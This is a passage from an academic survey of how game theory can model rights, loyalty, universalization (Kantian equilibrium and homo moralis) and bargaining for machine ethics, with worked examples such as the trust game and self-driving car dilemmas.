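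An effectivity function records only what people have the power to bring about. Deb (2004), in *Rights as alternative game forms*, distinguishes power from two other dimensions of rights, protocol and autonomy. He shows that, under a certain condition, the effectivity function captures everything in a game tree that matters to rights. He interprets this condition both as a form of individual liberty and as a rejection of consequentialism. A designer who relies on this result to replace a game tree with an effectivity function therefore accepts a moral assumption.

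### Why an employer's motives matter

An employer may dismiss a worker, but not for being a Muslim. Pattanaik and Xu use this case to argue that dividing physical actions into permitted and forbidden ones cannot represent many familiar rights. A game form that permits dismissal leaves the worker's freedom of religion unprotected, while one that forbids it prevents the employer from removing someone who does no work. They think that nearly every right to do something has this structure, because it forbids others to punish the holder for doing it.

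The modeller could replace "dismisses the worker" with two actions, "dismisses him for his religion" and "dismisses him for laziness". This gives the right verdicts, but only because she has written the motive into the description of the act.

Pattanaik and Xu's other suggestion is to permit or forbid whole strategies. Suppose the worker chooses Hinduism or Islam, and the employer then decides whether to dismiss him. The employer has four strategies:

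| If the worker is Hindu | If he is Muslim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| dismiss | dismiss | permitted |
| keep | keep | permitted |
| dismiss | keep | forbidden |
| keep | dismiss | forbidden |

The forbidden strategies are those in which dismissal depends on the worker's religion. Pattanaik and Xu add that this still involves motives, since the modeller infers why the employer dismisses someone from what he would have done in other circumstances.

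A court can only guess what a human employer would have done if the worker's religion had been different. If a program decides whom to dismiss, a tester can change the worker's religion in the input, keep everything else the same, and run the program again. Rights of this kind may therefore be easier to enforce against machines than against people. But the test depends on which options the modeller includes. An employer who dislikes all religious people would dismiss Hindus and Muslims alike, which the table permits. To detect this discrimination, the modeller would have to include the option that the worker has no religion.

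Other rights don't depend on motives. If someone owes you $50 and you are entitled to demand it back, he must pay when you ask. His reasons for refusing make no difference, so a game form can represent your right completely.

### Rights that nobody's action infringes

Some rights seem to protect people against an outcome, whoever causes it. Fleurbaey and Van Hees (2000), in *On rights in game forms*, distinguish these outcome-oriented rights from action-oriented ones. Suppose ten factories are each permitted to release a small amount of waste into a river, and the total makes the water undrinkable. If the villagers downstream have a right to clean water, that right is unfulfilled even though no factory has done anything forbidden.

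A modeller can represent such a right as a condition on the whole game form by requiring that no combination of permitted actions poison the river. Peleg uses effectivity functions in a similar way. In his example of a shared office, a rule against smoking near non-smokers gives any non-smoker the power to guarantee clear air. But many game forms would keep the river clean. One might halve every factory's allowance and another might close five factories, and the villagers' right doesn't determine which of these burdens is fair.

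In the opposite problem, someone adopts a forbidden strategy but may not have infringed a right. Pattanaik and Xu imagine an orthodox society that has just given women the legal right to go out unescorted. A husband means to punish his wife if she does, although the law forbids him to. His payoff is 80 if he punishes her and 60 if he doesn't, so his threat is credible. The table gives the wife's payoffs in two versions of the case.

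| | She stays in | She goes out, no punishment | She goes out and he punishes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1** | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| **Version 2** | 100 | 120 | 10 |

She stays home in both versions. In version 2 she does so only because she fears punishment, and Pattanaik and Xu hold that her husband has violated her right. In version 1 she would have stayed home anyway, and they think no court would accept her complaint. They are still uneasy about version 1 and call it a potential violation, because her preferences might change. Someone who thinks a threat wrongs a person even if she never wanted to do what it forbids would call both versions actual violations.

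Either way, a system that enforced rights by monitoring only what people did would record nothing wrong in version 1 or version 2, because the husband never punishes anyone. To find the violation in version 2, it would also need information about what he would have done and what she wanted.

### The conflict with mutual benefit returns

The game-form account explains why Tom has no complaint about his shirt, but it does not remove the conflict Sen found between rights and mutual benefit. Suppose there are two copies of the book, so that Prude and Lewd can each decide whether to read it. Whatever the other does, Lewd wants to read it and Prude does not. Each cares even more about whether the other reads it. The first number in each cell is Lewd's payoff, and the payoffs measure preference.

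| | Prude reads | Prude doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| **Lewd doesn't read** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Lewd reads** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These are the payoffs of Claudia and Laura's prisoner's dilemma, so each man follows his own taste. Lewd reads and Prude doesn't, though both would prefer the reverse. Saari and Petron's *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem* credits Ben Fine with noticing in 1975 that Sen's example is a prisoner's dilemma. Deb, Pattanaik and Laura Razzolini later showed that several versions of Sen's impossibility survive when rights are game forms.

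Saari and Petron propose limiting rights instead. They let a person be decisive over a pair of outcomes only if her choice does not impose a "strong negative externality" on someone else. A choice imposes one if the other person has the opposite preference over the pair and ranks at least one other outcome between the two. They prove that under this restriction, personal choices and the Pareto condition never rule out every outcome.

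However, the restriction takes away both men's rights when it is applied to the single copy of the book. Lewd's choice to read the book, rather than leave it unread, moves Prude from his best outcome to his worst, with a third outcome ranked between them. Prude's choice not to read it does the same to Lewd. If Prude could not read the book, that middle outcome would not exist, and Lewd would regain his right. It is strange that Lewd's freedom to read should depend on whether Prude could have read the book instead, and stranger that Prude can remove that freedom if he minds Lewd's reading enough.

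Saari and Petron also point out that people who meet repeatedly can reach the better outcome through *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. This leaves everyone's rights intact, but it requires a long series of similar choices and players who care enough about the future.

### Whether people may trade their rights

Prude and Lewd could also sign a contract in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Gibbard defended this solution in 1974, arguing that people may use their rights or bargain them away. If the contract is binding, both men get 2 instead of 1. But someone would have to check what each of them reads in private, and the right to read what one likes exists partly to prevent such checks.

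Bargains of this kind look worse when one party has little choice. McQuillin and Sugden adapt a case from Friedrich Hayek in which the owner of a mine is the only employer in town and wants her workers to attend her church. They compare two systems of rights in which nobody works for her unless both sides agree, and an unemployed man decides for himself whether to go to church. In the first, the employment contract can also settle whether the worker attends, and he then needs the owner's consent to change this. In the second, he always decides for himself. His freedom of worship is *alienable* in the first system, meaning that he can give it up, and *inalienable* in the second.

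Both systems have the same effectivity function. The worker can guarantee that he stays unemployed and attends church, or that he stays unemployed and does not attend. The owner can guarantee that he does not work for her. Together they can bring about any combination of work and worship. The function does not show whether the worker keeps his power over his own worship once the two have signed. McQuillin and Sugden therefore propose a richer model, the *transition function*, which can show what people remain free to do after a group has acted.

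Even the richer model doesn't settle which system is better. The signers of the American Declaration of Independence thought some rights were inalienable, while Thomas Hobbes thought that people give up their natural liberty when they form a state. A program that negotiates contracts for workers would need an answer, because if it treated every right as tradable, it would accept the church clause whenever the wage was high enough.

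### Who decides what the game form permits

Sen replied to the game-form account in 1992, warning his critics not to be "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'" (quoted in Suzumura and Yoshihara, *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, 2006). Someone has to decide which strategies each player may use, and Sen thought the reasons for that decision would bring back the concern with outcomes and preferences that the game form leaves out.

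Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the decision with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. The railway company can choose between two sets of rules. Under the first, the smoker may smoke freely, and the non-smoker may stay or leave. Under the second, the smoker needs the non-smoker's permission. The smoker would most like to smoke alone, but would rather smoke in company than not at all. The non-smoker would most like clean air, but would rather leave than sit in the smoke. Under the first rules, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. Under the second, the non-smoker refuses permission, and nobody smokes.

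The passengers and their preferences are the same in both cases, so the company's choice of rules decides whether there is a right to smoke or a right to clean air. Suzumura and Yoshihara suggest that a society could make such choices democratically. People would rank combinations of rules and results, which would let them value a fair procedure as well as its outcome. A further rule would combine these rankings, and Suzumura and Yoshihara identify conditions under which this works. The method still starts from people's moral judgments about rights and does not derive rights from the game.

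Conflicts between rights raise the same problem. Dowding and van Hees argue that no worthwhile set of rights lets everyone exercise all of them at once. For example, one person's freedom of speech can clash with another's right not to suffer verbal abuse. They conclude that somebody has to settle such conflicts by appealing to something outside the set of rights, usually other values. A game form doesn't show this step, because the modeller has already settled the conflict in specifying the outcomes, such as whether the air in the compartment is smoky or clean.

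### Wright's proposal for self-driving cars

Wright (2022) argues in *Rightful Machines* that the law should decide, drawing on Immanuel Kant. Kant separated duties of right, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not. He thought that moral equals will inevitably disagree about their rights, that none of them has the authority to impose an answer on the rest, and that only a legitimate public authority can settle such disputes without wronging anyone. Wright concludes that a machine should follow duties of right first, and ethical opinions only where those duties leave room.

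Wright contrasts this with the Moral Machine experiment, which asked millions of people online whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Most preferred to save the larger number, but many also favoured the young over the old, the fit over the overweight and high-status people over low-status people. Wright argues that a car that favoured high-status people would fail to treat people as equals.

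The proposal gives clear verdicts in some trolley cases. On the footbridge, the law already forbids pushing the large man, and this takes priority over any ethical duty to save the five. The driver of a runaway trolley, however, has a legal duty to drive safely, so staying on course and killing five people violates a duty too. This gives a designer a legal basis for refusing to treat "stay on course" as a passive action. But turning also violates a duty of right, so the driver's duties conflict. Wright finds it reasonable to fall back on killing fewer people, but doubts that justice requires it, since justice normally forbids violating one person's rights for a greater good. Justice does require a legislature or court to settle the conflict, and different places may settle it differently.

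*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of the argument, describes five people illegally crossing a highway in front of a self-driving car, which can avoid them only by swerving into a motorcyclist. If manufacturers are liable regardless of fault, they will program the car to swerve, because compensating for one death costs less than compensating for five. If victims who were at fault cannot recover damages, manufacturers will program the car to drive on and kill the five. The paper regards both liability rules as legitimate.

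In this example, each rule changes only what the deaths cost the manufacturer, which works like a penalty in its payoffs. Neither rule forbids the car to swerve or to drive on, so the example does not show the law settling a conflict of rights. If compensation depended on lost earnings, killing one rich motorcyclist could cost more than killing five poor pedestrians, and the car would then favour people of high status after all. The 2022 paper leaves out the example but still says that liability rules may differ between places.

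Wright also holds that duties of right concern only outward conduct and can be stated without mentioning motives, which would make them very well suited to a game form. His claim is true of debts and most traffic law, but not of a worker's right not to be dismissed for his religion, which is enforceable in most modern societies and depends on why the employer acted.

Laws can also conflict by accident. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* takes an example from Pablo Navarro and Jorge Rodríguez in which one law requires drivers to stop at stop signs, another forbids stopping in front of military bases, and a local agency puts a stop sign in front of a base. The standard logic of obligation cannot describe this conflict, because one of its theorems is that obligations never conflict. Wright argues that a logic for machines should expose such conflicts so that people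 can explicitly qualify the rights and duties that cause them.

Peleg's definition of a game form lists only lawful strategies and requires every player to have at least one, so it cannot describe the driver at the base, who has none. Pattanaik and Xu's trees also include forbidden actions, so they can show that stopping and driving on are both forbidden. A program could search such a tree for every point at which a car has no permitted action and report these points before anyone sells the car. Somebody with the authority to change the law would then have to decide whether cars should stop.

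## Solution concepts that build in loyalty or universalization

A machine that is forbidden some actions must still choose among the rest. In a game model, the solution concept determines that choice, and game theorists built the standard concepts for players who pursue only their own payoffs. Some computer scientists and economists have therefore changed the solution concept. In one approach, players are loyal to those who have trusted them, and in another, each player considers what would happen if everyone acted as she does.

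### What an equilibrium leaves open

A Nash equilibrium guarantees only that no player gains by deviating alone. It need not be fair or even good for the players, and the only equilibrium in Claudia and Laura's single exchange is bad for both.

If they trade repeatedly, they have too many equilibria instead. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another exchange, and each trader will stop keeping promises for good once the other departs from their usual pattern. Both can then keep every promise, because a trader who breaks one gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in each later exchange, and she can expect nine of those. But both breaking every promise is also an equilibrium, and so is Claudia keeping all her promises while Laura breaks every third one. Claudia then averages 4/3 per exchange, which is less than Laura's 7/3 but more than the 1 she would get if cooperation ended.

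The *folk theorem* generalizes the example. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, almost any feasible payoffs can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold her down to. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2025) notes that such theorems usually leave trust implicit in the weight players give the future and do not model how trust changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar result for norms from work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which a willingness to punish offenders can stabilize potentially any norm, good or bad. A designer who tells a program to find an equilibrium of a repeated game therefore still has to specify which one.

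### The trust game

The trust game, Conitzer and colleagues' main example, has the opposite problem. Backward induction gives a single answer that few people accept. Player 1 has $100 and can send any part of it to player 2. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and player 2 can return any part of what he receives. The table shows a simplified version in which player 1 sends multiples of $50 and player 2 returns multiples of $100.

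| Player 1 sends | Player 2 receives | Player 2 returns | Player 1 ends with | Player 2 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | – | $100 | $0 |
| $50 | $150 | $0 | $50 | $150 |
| $50 | $150 | $100 | $150 | $50 |
| $100 | $300 | $0 | $0 | $300 |
| $100 | $300 | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| $100 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $100 |
| $100 | $300 | $300 | $300 | $0 |

If payoffs measure each player's own money, player 2 returns nothing, however much he receives. Player 1 can predict this, so she sends nothing, and they end up with $100 and $0 when they could have had $200 and $100.

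When Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the game in 1995, people generally gave money in both roles. Conitzer and colleagues think the game is too simple for poor reasoning to be the main explanation. They suggest that many people think it wrong for player 2 to keep everything after player 1 has trusted him, and that player 1 expects player 2 to think so too.

Making player 2 altruistic, so that his payoff at each end point includes some of player 1's money, does not capture this, because altruism of this kind depends only on the final amounts. Suppose the experimenter took $50 from player 1 without giving her a choice, tripled it and gave it to player 2. He would have the same $150 and the same two options as if she had sent the money herself, so an altruist must make the same choice in both cases. Someone who objects to betrayal may judge the cases differently, because player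 1 trusted player 2 only when she chose to send the money.

Player 1 moves in one case but not in the other, so the two cases have different trees. The tree therefore contains the morally relevant fact, and the error comes from using only the end points. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a program has to work out what the players owe each other while solving the game, rather than first settling how much each player cares about the others.

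Experiments support the idea that people treat betrayal as more than a bad result. Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes two games that Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser ran with about a thousand people around the world. Bohnet says that taking a risk is very different when the uncertainty comes from another person rather than from nature. Regner (2016), in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, studied how people behave after someone trusts them. Earlier work had found that people give less in a dictator game when they have an excuse for selfishness. Regner added an opening move in which the other player could either take a safe option or trust the decider. People who had been trusted still chose selfishly more often when they had an excuse. Rates of returning money therefore partly reflect how easily people can excuse keeping it, and a designer who copied those rates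 would also build the effect of these excuses into the machine.

### Solving the game again after each change of preferences

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) proposed a solution concept for such cases in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*. As Conitzer and colleagues summarize it, a program repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game with the players' current preferences.
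2. Change the preferences, so that (for example) player 2 wants player 1 to get at least what she could have got in that solution, unless this would leave him with less than he would have got in it.
3. Solve the game again.

The table applies these steps to the simplified trust game.

| Round | What player 2 wants player 1 to end with | He returns, if she sends $50 | He returns, if she sends $100 | She sends | Result |
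|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no minimum | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100, $0 |
| 2 | at least $100 | $100 | $100 | $50 | $150, $50 |
| 3 | at least $150 | $100 | $200 | $100 | $200, $100 |

In round 1, both players are selfish. Player 1 could have kept her $100, so in round 2 player 2 makes sure that she does not lose by trusting him. If she sends $50, he can only do this by returning $100, which leaves her with a profit. That raises the minimum for round 3, and she now does best to send everything. A fourth round gives the same result as the third.

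The outcome depends on how finely the players can divide the money. If player 2 can return any amount, in round 2 he returns exactly what player 1 sent. She then ends up with $100 whatever she sends, and has no selfish reason to send anything. If she sends all $100 anyway, player 2 keeps the entire $200 gain. The procedure thus protects player 1 from betrayal but doesn't determine how the players share the benefits of trust, which in the simplified version was settled by the size of the banknotes.

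The procedure's result also doesn't depend on what the trust is for. Suppose player 1 is a builder who bribes an official, who can repay her with a contract worth more than the bribe. If their payoffs match those of the trust game, the procedure has the official award the contract, even though the public, who are not players in the game, pay for it.

Adding them is not simple, because the concept covers only two players with *perfect information*, meaning each can see every earlier move. With three players, loyalty to one may require disloyalty to another, as it does for the official. With imperfect information, player 2 might not know whether player 1 trusted him or the money reached him by accident. In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues suggested both extensions as research directions, along with solution concepts for other ethical concerns. No direct extension seems to have followed. They also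 proposed a more modest role for such concepts, in which their verdict of "right" or "wrong" would be one input to a program that learns from human moral judgments.

### Other ways to make trust pay

Several game theorists have instead changed the payoffs or the players' reasoning. *Prior Independent Equilibria and Linear Multi-dimensional Bayesian Games* (2018) adds a second, "conscience" game, whose baseline has player 2 return two-thirds of what he received, so that both gain equally. How much player 1 should send then depends on what she believes about player 2. The model gives a definite way to share the gain only because the modeller built one in. In *Aversion to norm-breaking*, López-Pérez (2008) gives players a dislike of breaking norms, which can make their choices depend on what happened earlier. Okayasu applies *sequential reciprocity equilibrium*, in which players respond to how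 kind they believe the others have been, to situations of trust that backward induction cannot explain.

Fourny (2014) keeps the players selfish but assumes that they predict one another perfectly and that everyone knows this. The resulting *perfect prediction equilibrium* always exists, is unique, and is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. The selfish solution of the trust game is not Pareto optimal. But perfect prediction is a very strong assumption, and a Pareto optimal outcome can still give one player everything.

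Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, point out that a designer who could build either an ethical agent or a selfish one faces a moral dilemma herself. They prefer to change the game, rather than the agents' solution concept, so that selfish agents behave well. Their social contract redistributes payoffs so that selfish players choose the morally best actions, every player expects to do at least as well as before, and the scheme needs no outside money.

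Claudia and Laura could sign such a contract if their payoffs measured money. Suppose a trader who breaks her promise while the other performs must pay the other 1.5, which leaves each with 1.5. Each trader then does better by performing, whatever the other does. She gets 2 instead of 1.5 if the other performs, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other breaks her promise. Both therefore perform and get 2 each.

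Davoust and Rovatsos prove that a suitable contract exists for any game if the moral aim is to maximize the sum of payoffs and the players can predict how they would play without the contract. For any substantially different aim, such as helping the worst off, some games have no such contract. If selfish play already produces the largest total, there is no extra payoff to offer the winners for accepting a fairer result. Even the successful contracts benefit only those who sign them. For example, two sellers could use the same fine to enforce an agreement to keep prices high.

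### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Players cannot use loyalty to decide how to act when nobody has trusted anybody yet, as when two strangers act at the same moment. They can still use *universalization*, judging an act by what would happen if everyone in the same position did it.

The economist John Roemer turned this idea into a solution concept called *Kantian equilibrium*, a set of actions such that no player would prefer everyone to change theirs in the same way. In a symmetric game, where all players have the same options and face the same payoffs, each picks the action that would be best if all of them took it. Claudia and Laura get 2 each if both perform and 1 each if both break, so both perform. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, notes that two other ideas lead to the same rule. According to Douglas Hofstadter's *superrationality*,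 equally rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion, so each can rule out outcomes in which they act differently. In *team reasoning*, each player asks what "we" should do.

Few people are so consistent, and the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull allow for degrees. Their *homo moralis* has the payoff

*u* = (1 − *k*) · π(*x*, *y*) + *k* · π(*x*, *x*),

where *x* is her own strategy, *y* is the other player's and π is her material payoff. The first term is what she actually gets. The second is what she would get if the other player did the same as she does. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality.

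Suppose the numbers in Claudia and Laura's table are material payoffs. If Laura performs, Claudia's *u* is 2 for performing and 3 − 2*k* for breaking. If Laura breaks, Claudia's *u* is 2*k* for performing and 1 for breaking.

| *k* | Laura performs: perform or break | Laura breaks: perform or break |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 or 3 | 0 or 1 |
| ¼ | 2 or 2.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| ½ | 2 or 2 | 1 or 1 |
| ¾ | 2 or 1.5 | 1.5 or 1 |
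| 1 | 2 or 1 | 2 or 1 |

If *k* is ½ or more, performing is at least as good as breaking, whatever Laura does. Istrate is therefore wrong, for these payoffs, to write that *homo moralis* acts selfishly in the prisoner's dilemma unless *k* is 1.

The two thresholds coincide only because of the numbers in this table. Suppose the payoff for breaking a promise to someone who keeps hers were 4 instead of 3. When Laura performs, a trader with *k* = 0.6 would then get 2 for performing and 2.2 for breaking. When Laura breaks, the trader would get 1.2 for performing and 1 for breaking. The trader would therefore break her promise only if Laura kept hers. Loyalty requires nearly the reverse, so a designer can't treat universalization as a more general form of loyalty.

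Alger and Weibull derived these preferences from a model of evolution in which people cannot see one another's preferences. In that model, a positive *k* is stable when people tend to meet others of their own type. This result could explain why people universalize, but it doesn't show that they should.

The philosopher Jon Elster has objected that universalizing looks like magical thinking, as though Claudia could make Laura perform by performing herself. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (Fosgerau and Weibull, 2026) replies that *k* describes a preference, not a belief. Someone with a high *k* uses the thought experiment only to decide what is right and does not expect others to copy her.

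Their own application, to air travel, shows the strength of the approach, which uses a single number to make a traveller take account of harm that would otherwise seem too small to matter. In a large population, one person's flight does so little harm to each of the others that a selfish traveller ignores the damage. A moral traveller flies only if the flight's value to her exceeds its price by at least a fraction *k* of the damage it does. If the flight is worth $30 more to her than its price and does $100 of damage, she flies with *k* = 0.2 but not with *k* = 0.5.

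### Who takes the wine?

Universalization works badly when the best result requires people to do different things. Suppose two guests at a party both want the last bottle of wine, and each must decide whether to claim it without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is the first guest's payoff.

| | Second guest leaves it | Second guest claims it |
|---|---|---|
| **First guest leaves it** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
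| **First guest claims it** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

If both must take the same action, they should both leave the bottle, and nobody drinks it. They can do better by choosing at random. If each claims the bottle with probability *p*, a guest gets it to herself with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and ends up in a quarrel with probability *p*². Her expected payoff is

*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*² = *p* − 2*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = ¼, where it is ⅛. More than half the time (9 times in 16), neither guest claims the wine.

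This is still better than the equilibrium in which both guests randomize, where each claims the bottle with probability ½ and has an expected payoff of 0. But it is much worse than giving the bottle to the winner of a coin toss that both can see, which is worth ½ to each. Bargaining theory offers other ways to settle who gets the wine, but they also require more than each guest choosing separately.

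Hofstadter's *Platonia dilemma* has the same structure with more people. Twenty people may each submit their name for a prize, and a person wins only if hers is the only name submitted. The best common strategy is to submit with probability 1/20, but the prize then goes unclaimed more than 60% of the time. If they could use a shared lottery to choose who submits, someone would always win.

Istrate therefore extends Kantian equilibrium from common actions to common procedures. For example, each guest tosses a coin and tells the other the result. If the coins match, the first guest claims the bottle, and if they differ, the second does. Both follow the same instructions, although only one gets the wine. The extension builds on *program equilibrium*, in which players choose programs that can read one another's code.

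A designer has to limit what such instructions may contain, because "If you are Claudia, perform; if you are Laura, break" is also a single procedure that both traders could follow. Istrate shows that, without limits on how programs use players' identities, every mixture of Pareto-optimal outcomes counts as Kantian, including those in which Laura exploits Claudia. The proposed solution lets programs use identities only in ways that treat the players symmetrically, so it applies only to games with enough symmetry.

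### Finding and coordinating on a common strategy

Even in symmetric games, the best common strategy can be hard to find. Istrate proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether two players can both reach a given payoff by randomizing in the same way, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. The proof uses a game in which each player names one member of a social network. Both get 1 if the two people they name are friends, and 0 otherwise. Their best common strategy is to name someone at random from the largest group whose members are all friends with one another. If that group has *m* members, the players name the same person, and get 0, with probability 1/*m*, so each has an expected payoff of 1 − 1/*m*. A method for computing the best payoff would therefore also give the size of the group, which is already known to be NP-hard to find. The wine game has only two actions,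 so its solution takes a line of algebra, but the difficulty matters for machines with very many options.

A game can also have several best common actions. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right. Neither rule is better, so universalization does not determine which one to follow. If each driver picks a side at random, they collide half the time.

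The loss grows quickly with the number of players. Istrate proves that if *n* players choose among *r* equally good common actions, failing to coordinate can reduce their payoff by a factor of up to *r* to the power *n* − 1. For example, if five robots must meet at one of three loading bays to do a job and each picks a bay at random, they all choose the same bay only once in 81 attempts on average. Machines can often avoid this by communicating or following a convention, but then the convention decides part of what the moral rule was meant to decide.

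Because of these problems, Istrate recommends several simpler solution concepts that a computer can find quickly. One maximizes the expected payoff of the worst-off player, and another maximizes the sum of expected payoffs. If two friends are choosing between concerts, and their payoffs are 6 and 1 at the first and 3 and 2 at the second, maximizing the worst-off friend's payoff selects the second concert (2 rather than 1), while maximizing the sum selects the first (7 rather than 5). The designer therefore has to make the moral choice between the two rules before the program runs.

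### What counts as doing the same thing

In the drivers' case, whether a safe common rule exists also depends on how the modeller names the options. Suppose the road has a hill on one side and a river on the other, and the modeller calls the options "hill side" and "river side" instead of "left" and "right". The road and the cars are unchanged, but the drivers now crash if they both take the "same" action. Their best common strategy is to choose at random, and they crash half the time.

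Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, identifies this dependence on labels as a general weakness of both *homo moralis* and Kantian equilibrium. The wording changes the answer even for a player who reasons perfectly, which goes beyond the earlier finding that words such as "nice" can sway people's judgments. Many acts also fit several descriptions. A woman who lies to a murderer to protect a friend could universalize "lying", "lying to murderers" or "protecting friends", with different results.

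Unequal roles make the question harder. In the trust game, one player sends money and the other returns it, so they have no action in common. Roemer handles some unequal cases by asking whether a player would like everyone to change what they do by the same proportion. For example, two fishermen with different boats might each consider whether they would like both to fish 10% less. This method works only for actions that can be increased or decreased by a proportion.

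In Alger and Weibull's *veil of ignorance*, a player judges a strategy for all the roles without knowing which one she will have. In the trust game, a strategy covers how much to send as player 1 and how much to return as player 2. Suppose each player has an equal chance of either role, both follow the same strategy, and payoffs measure money. If player 1 sends *s* dollars, they end up with 100 + 2*s* dollars between them, so each expects 50 + *s*. This is highest when player 1 sends all $100.

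The amount that player 2 returns does not appear in the formula. Money he returns is a loss in one role and an equal gain in the other, so a perfect universalizer has no reason to return it or keep it. If *k* is even slightly below 1, he returns nothing, because returning money still lowers his payoff in the real game. Universalization therefore gives player 1 a reason to trust but gives player 2 no reason to honor that trust. The result changes if payoffs measure welfare and an extra dollar is worth more to someone who has less. Player 2 should then return $150, because equal shares produce more welfare, not because player 1 trusted him.

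Salonia proposes a different standard, the *equal sacrifice principle*. A player who considers changing her behaviour imagines the others changing theirs in a way that makes an equal difference to how far their aims are satisfied. The result then does not depend on how the actions are named, and in symmetric games it agrees with the earlier models. To use the principle in a machine, however, the designer must be able to compare one player's sacrifice with another's, which standard solution concepts avoid.

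### Whether people universalize

Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) tested whether people reason this way, in experiments that Salonia cites in support of such models. Participants judged a fisherman who wanted to use a new, more powerful hook. The hook did no harm if only a few people used it, but the fish would die out if many did. Participants found using it less acceptable when many others also wanted to, even though the fisherman's own use would do no damage. Children showed a similar pattern.

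These judgments fit a slightly different question from Roemer's. Participants seem to have asked what would happen if everyone felt free to use the hook, which would do no harm if hardly anyone wanted to. If they had asked what would happen if everyone used it, the number of people who wanted to would not have mattered. The distinction matters for ordinary choices. If everybody became a dentist, there would be no food, but nobody thinks it wrong to become one. A model can allow for this by having players universalize a rule instead of an act. Fosgerau and Weibull's consumers do this, because their strategies specify whether to buy based on how much they value the product.

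People may universalize as a substitute for talking because it takes less time and effort. *Resource rational contractualism* argues that much of moral psychology serves to reach or apply agreements, and that the ideal method, bringing everyone together to talk, is usually impractical. If so, a machine that can negotiate with other machines in milliseconds has less need to universalize.

Researchers have begun to try the idea on language models. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, Samoylenko had models share limited computing resources and prompted some of them to reason in Kantian terms. Those models could do so, with several qualifications, and it sometimes helped. But the results depended on the prompt's wording, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better. Developers can instead train a model on *homo moralis* payoffs.

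### How Kantian these rules are

Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will to be universal laws. Istrate reports that Roemer recognizes that the connection to Kant is loose, and that one could also read his solution concept as *rule utilitarianism*, the view that people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

One difference between Kant's test and Kantian equilibrium is what makes a principle fail. In Kant's example, a man borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man could not carry out his plan. His principle defeats itself, so Kant did not need to measure how much worse off people would be. Kantian equilibrium selects the behaviour with the highest payoff when everyone behaves the same way, so it would select false promises if they somehow gave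 higher payoffs than honesty.

Still, the motive is not consequentialist in the usual sense, because it ignores some of what will actually happen. A trader with *k* = 1 does her part even when she knows that Laura will break her promise and leave her with nothing. Salonia adds that money cannot always compensate such people for giving up the act they think right, but it can always compensate people who care only about material results.

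But what would happen if others did the same still matters, and policy can change it. In Fosgerau and Weibull's model, the government can tax each flight by exactly the damage it does and share the revenue among all consumers. Moral travellers who know this, and whose *k* is below 1, then fly as often as selfish ones. If everyone flew more, the extra revenue would make up for the extra damage, though this would not reassure someone who believed that polluting was wrong in itself.

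Kant also held that people must never treat others merely as means, but neither Kantian equilibrium nor *homo moralis* contains such a ban. In Transplant, suppose the healthy patient and the five dying ones judge the surgeon's policy from behind a veil of ignorance, each with an equal chance of being any of the six. Each has a five in six chance of living if the surgeon always operates in such cases, and a one in six chance if she never does. Without such a ban, a player who maximizes her payoff under a uniform policy therefore chooses that the surgeon operate.

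A defender could reply that if surgeons followed this policy, healthy people would avoid hospitals and more people would die. That may well be true, and universalization is good at finding such effects. But then the healthy patient is safe only because other people would be afraid, and a surgeon who kept the policy secret would have no reason to spare him.

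## Bargaining models and what they assume about fairness

Bargaining theory studies what people would agree to when each knows who she is, what she wants and what she will get if the talks fail. The healthy patient in Transplant can therefore refuse a bargain because he knows the organs are his, which he wouldn't know behind a veil of ignorance. In a bargaining model, the two guests can also negotiate over shares of the last bottle of wine instead of deciding separately whether to claim it.

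### Nash's solution

A bargaining problem, as John Nash defined it, has two parts. One is the set of payoffs that the parties can reach by agreement. The other is the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. In 1950 Nash looked for a rule that picks one agreement from every such problem and meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* lists:

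- *Pareto optimality*: no other available agreement is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they get equal payoffs.
- *Scale invariance*: the agreement stays the same if the modeller measures one party's payoffs from a different zero or in a different unit.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing agreements that the rule did not pick leaves its choice unchanged.

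Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, it picks the one with the largest *Nash product*,

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u* is a party's payoff from the agreement and *d* is her payoff from disagreement. Each bracket is therefore what one party gains by agreeing.

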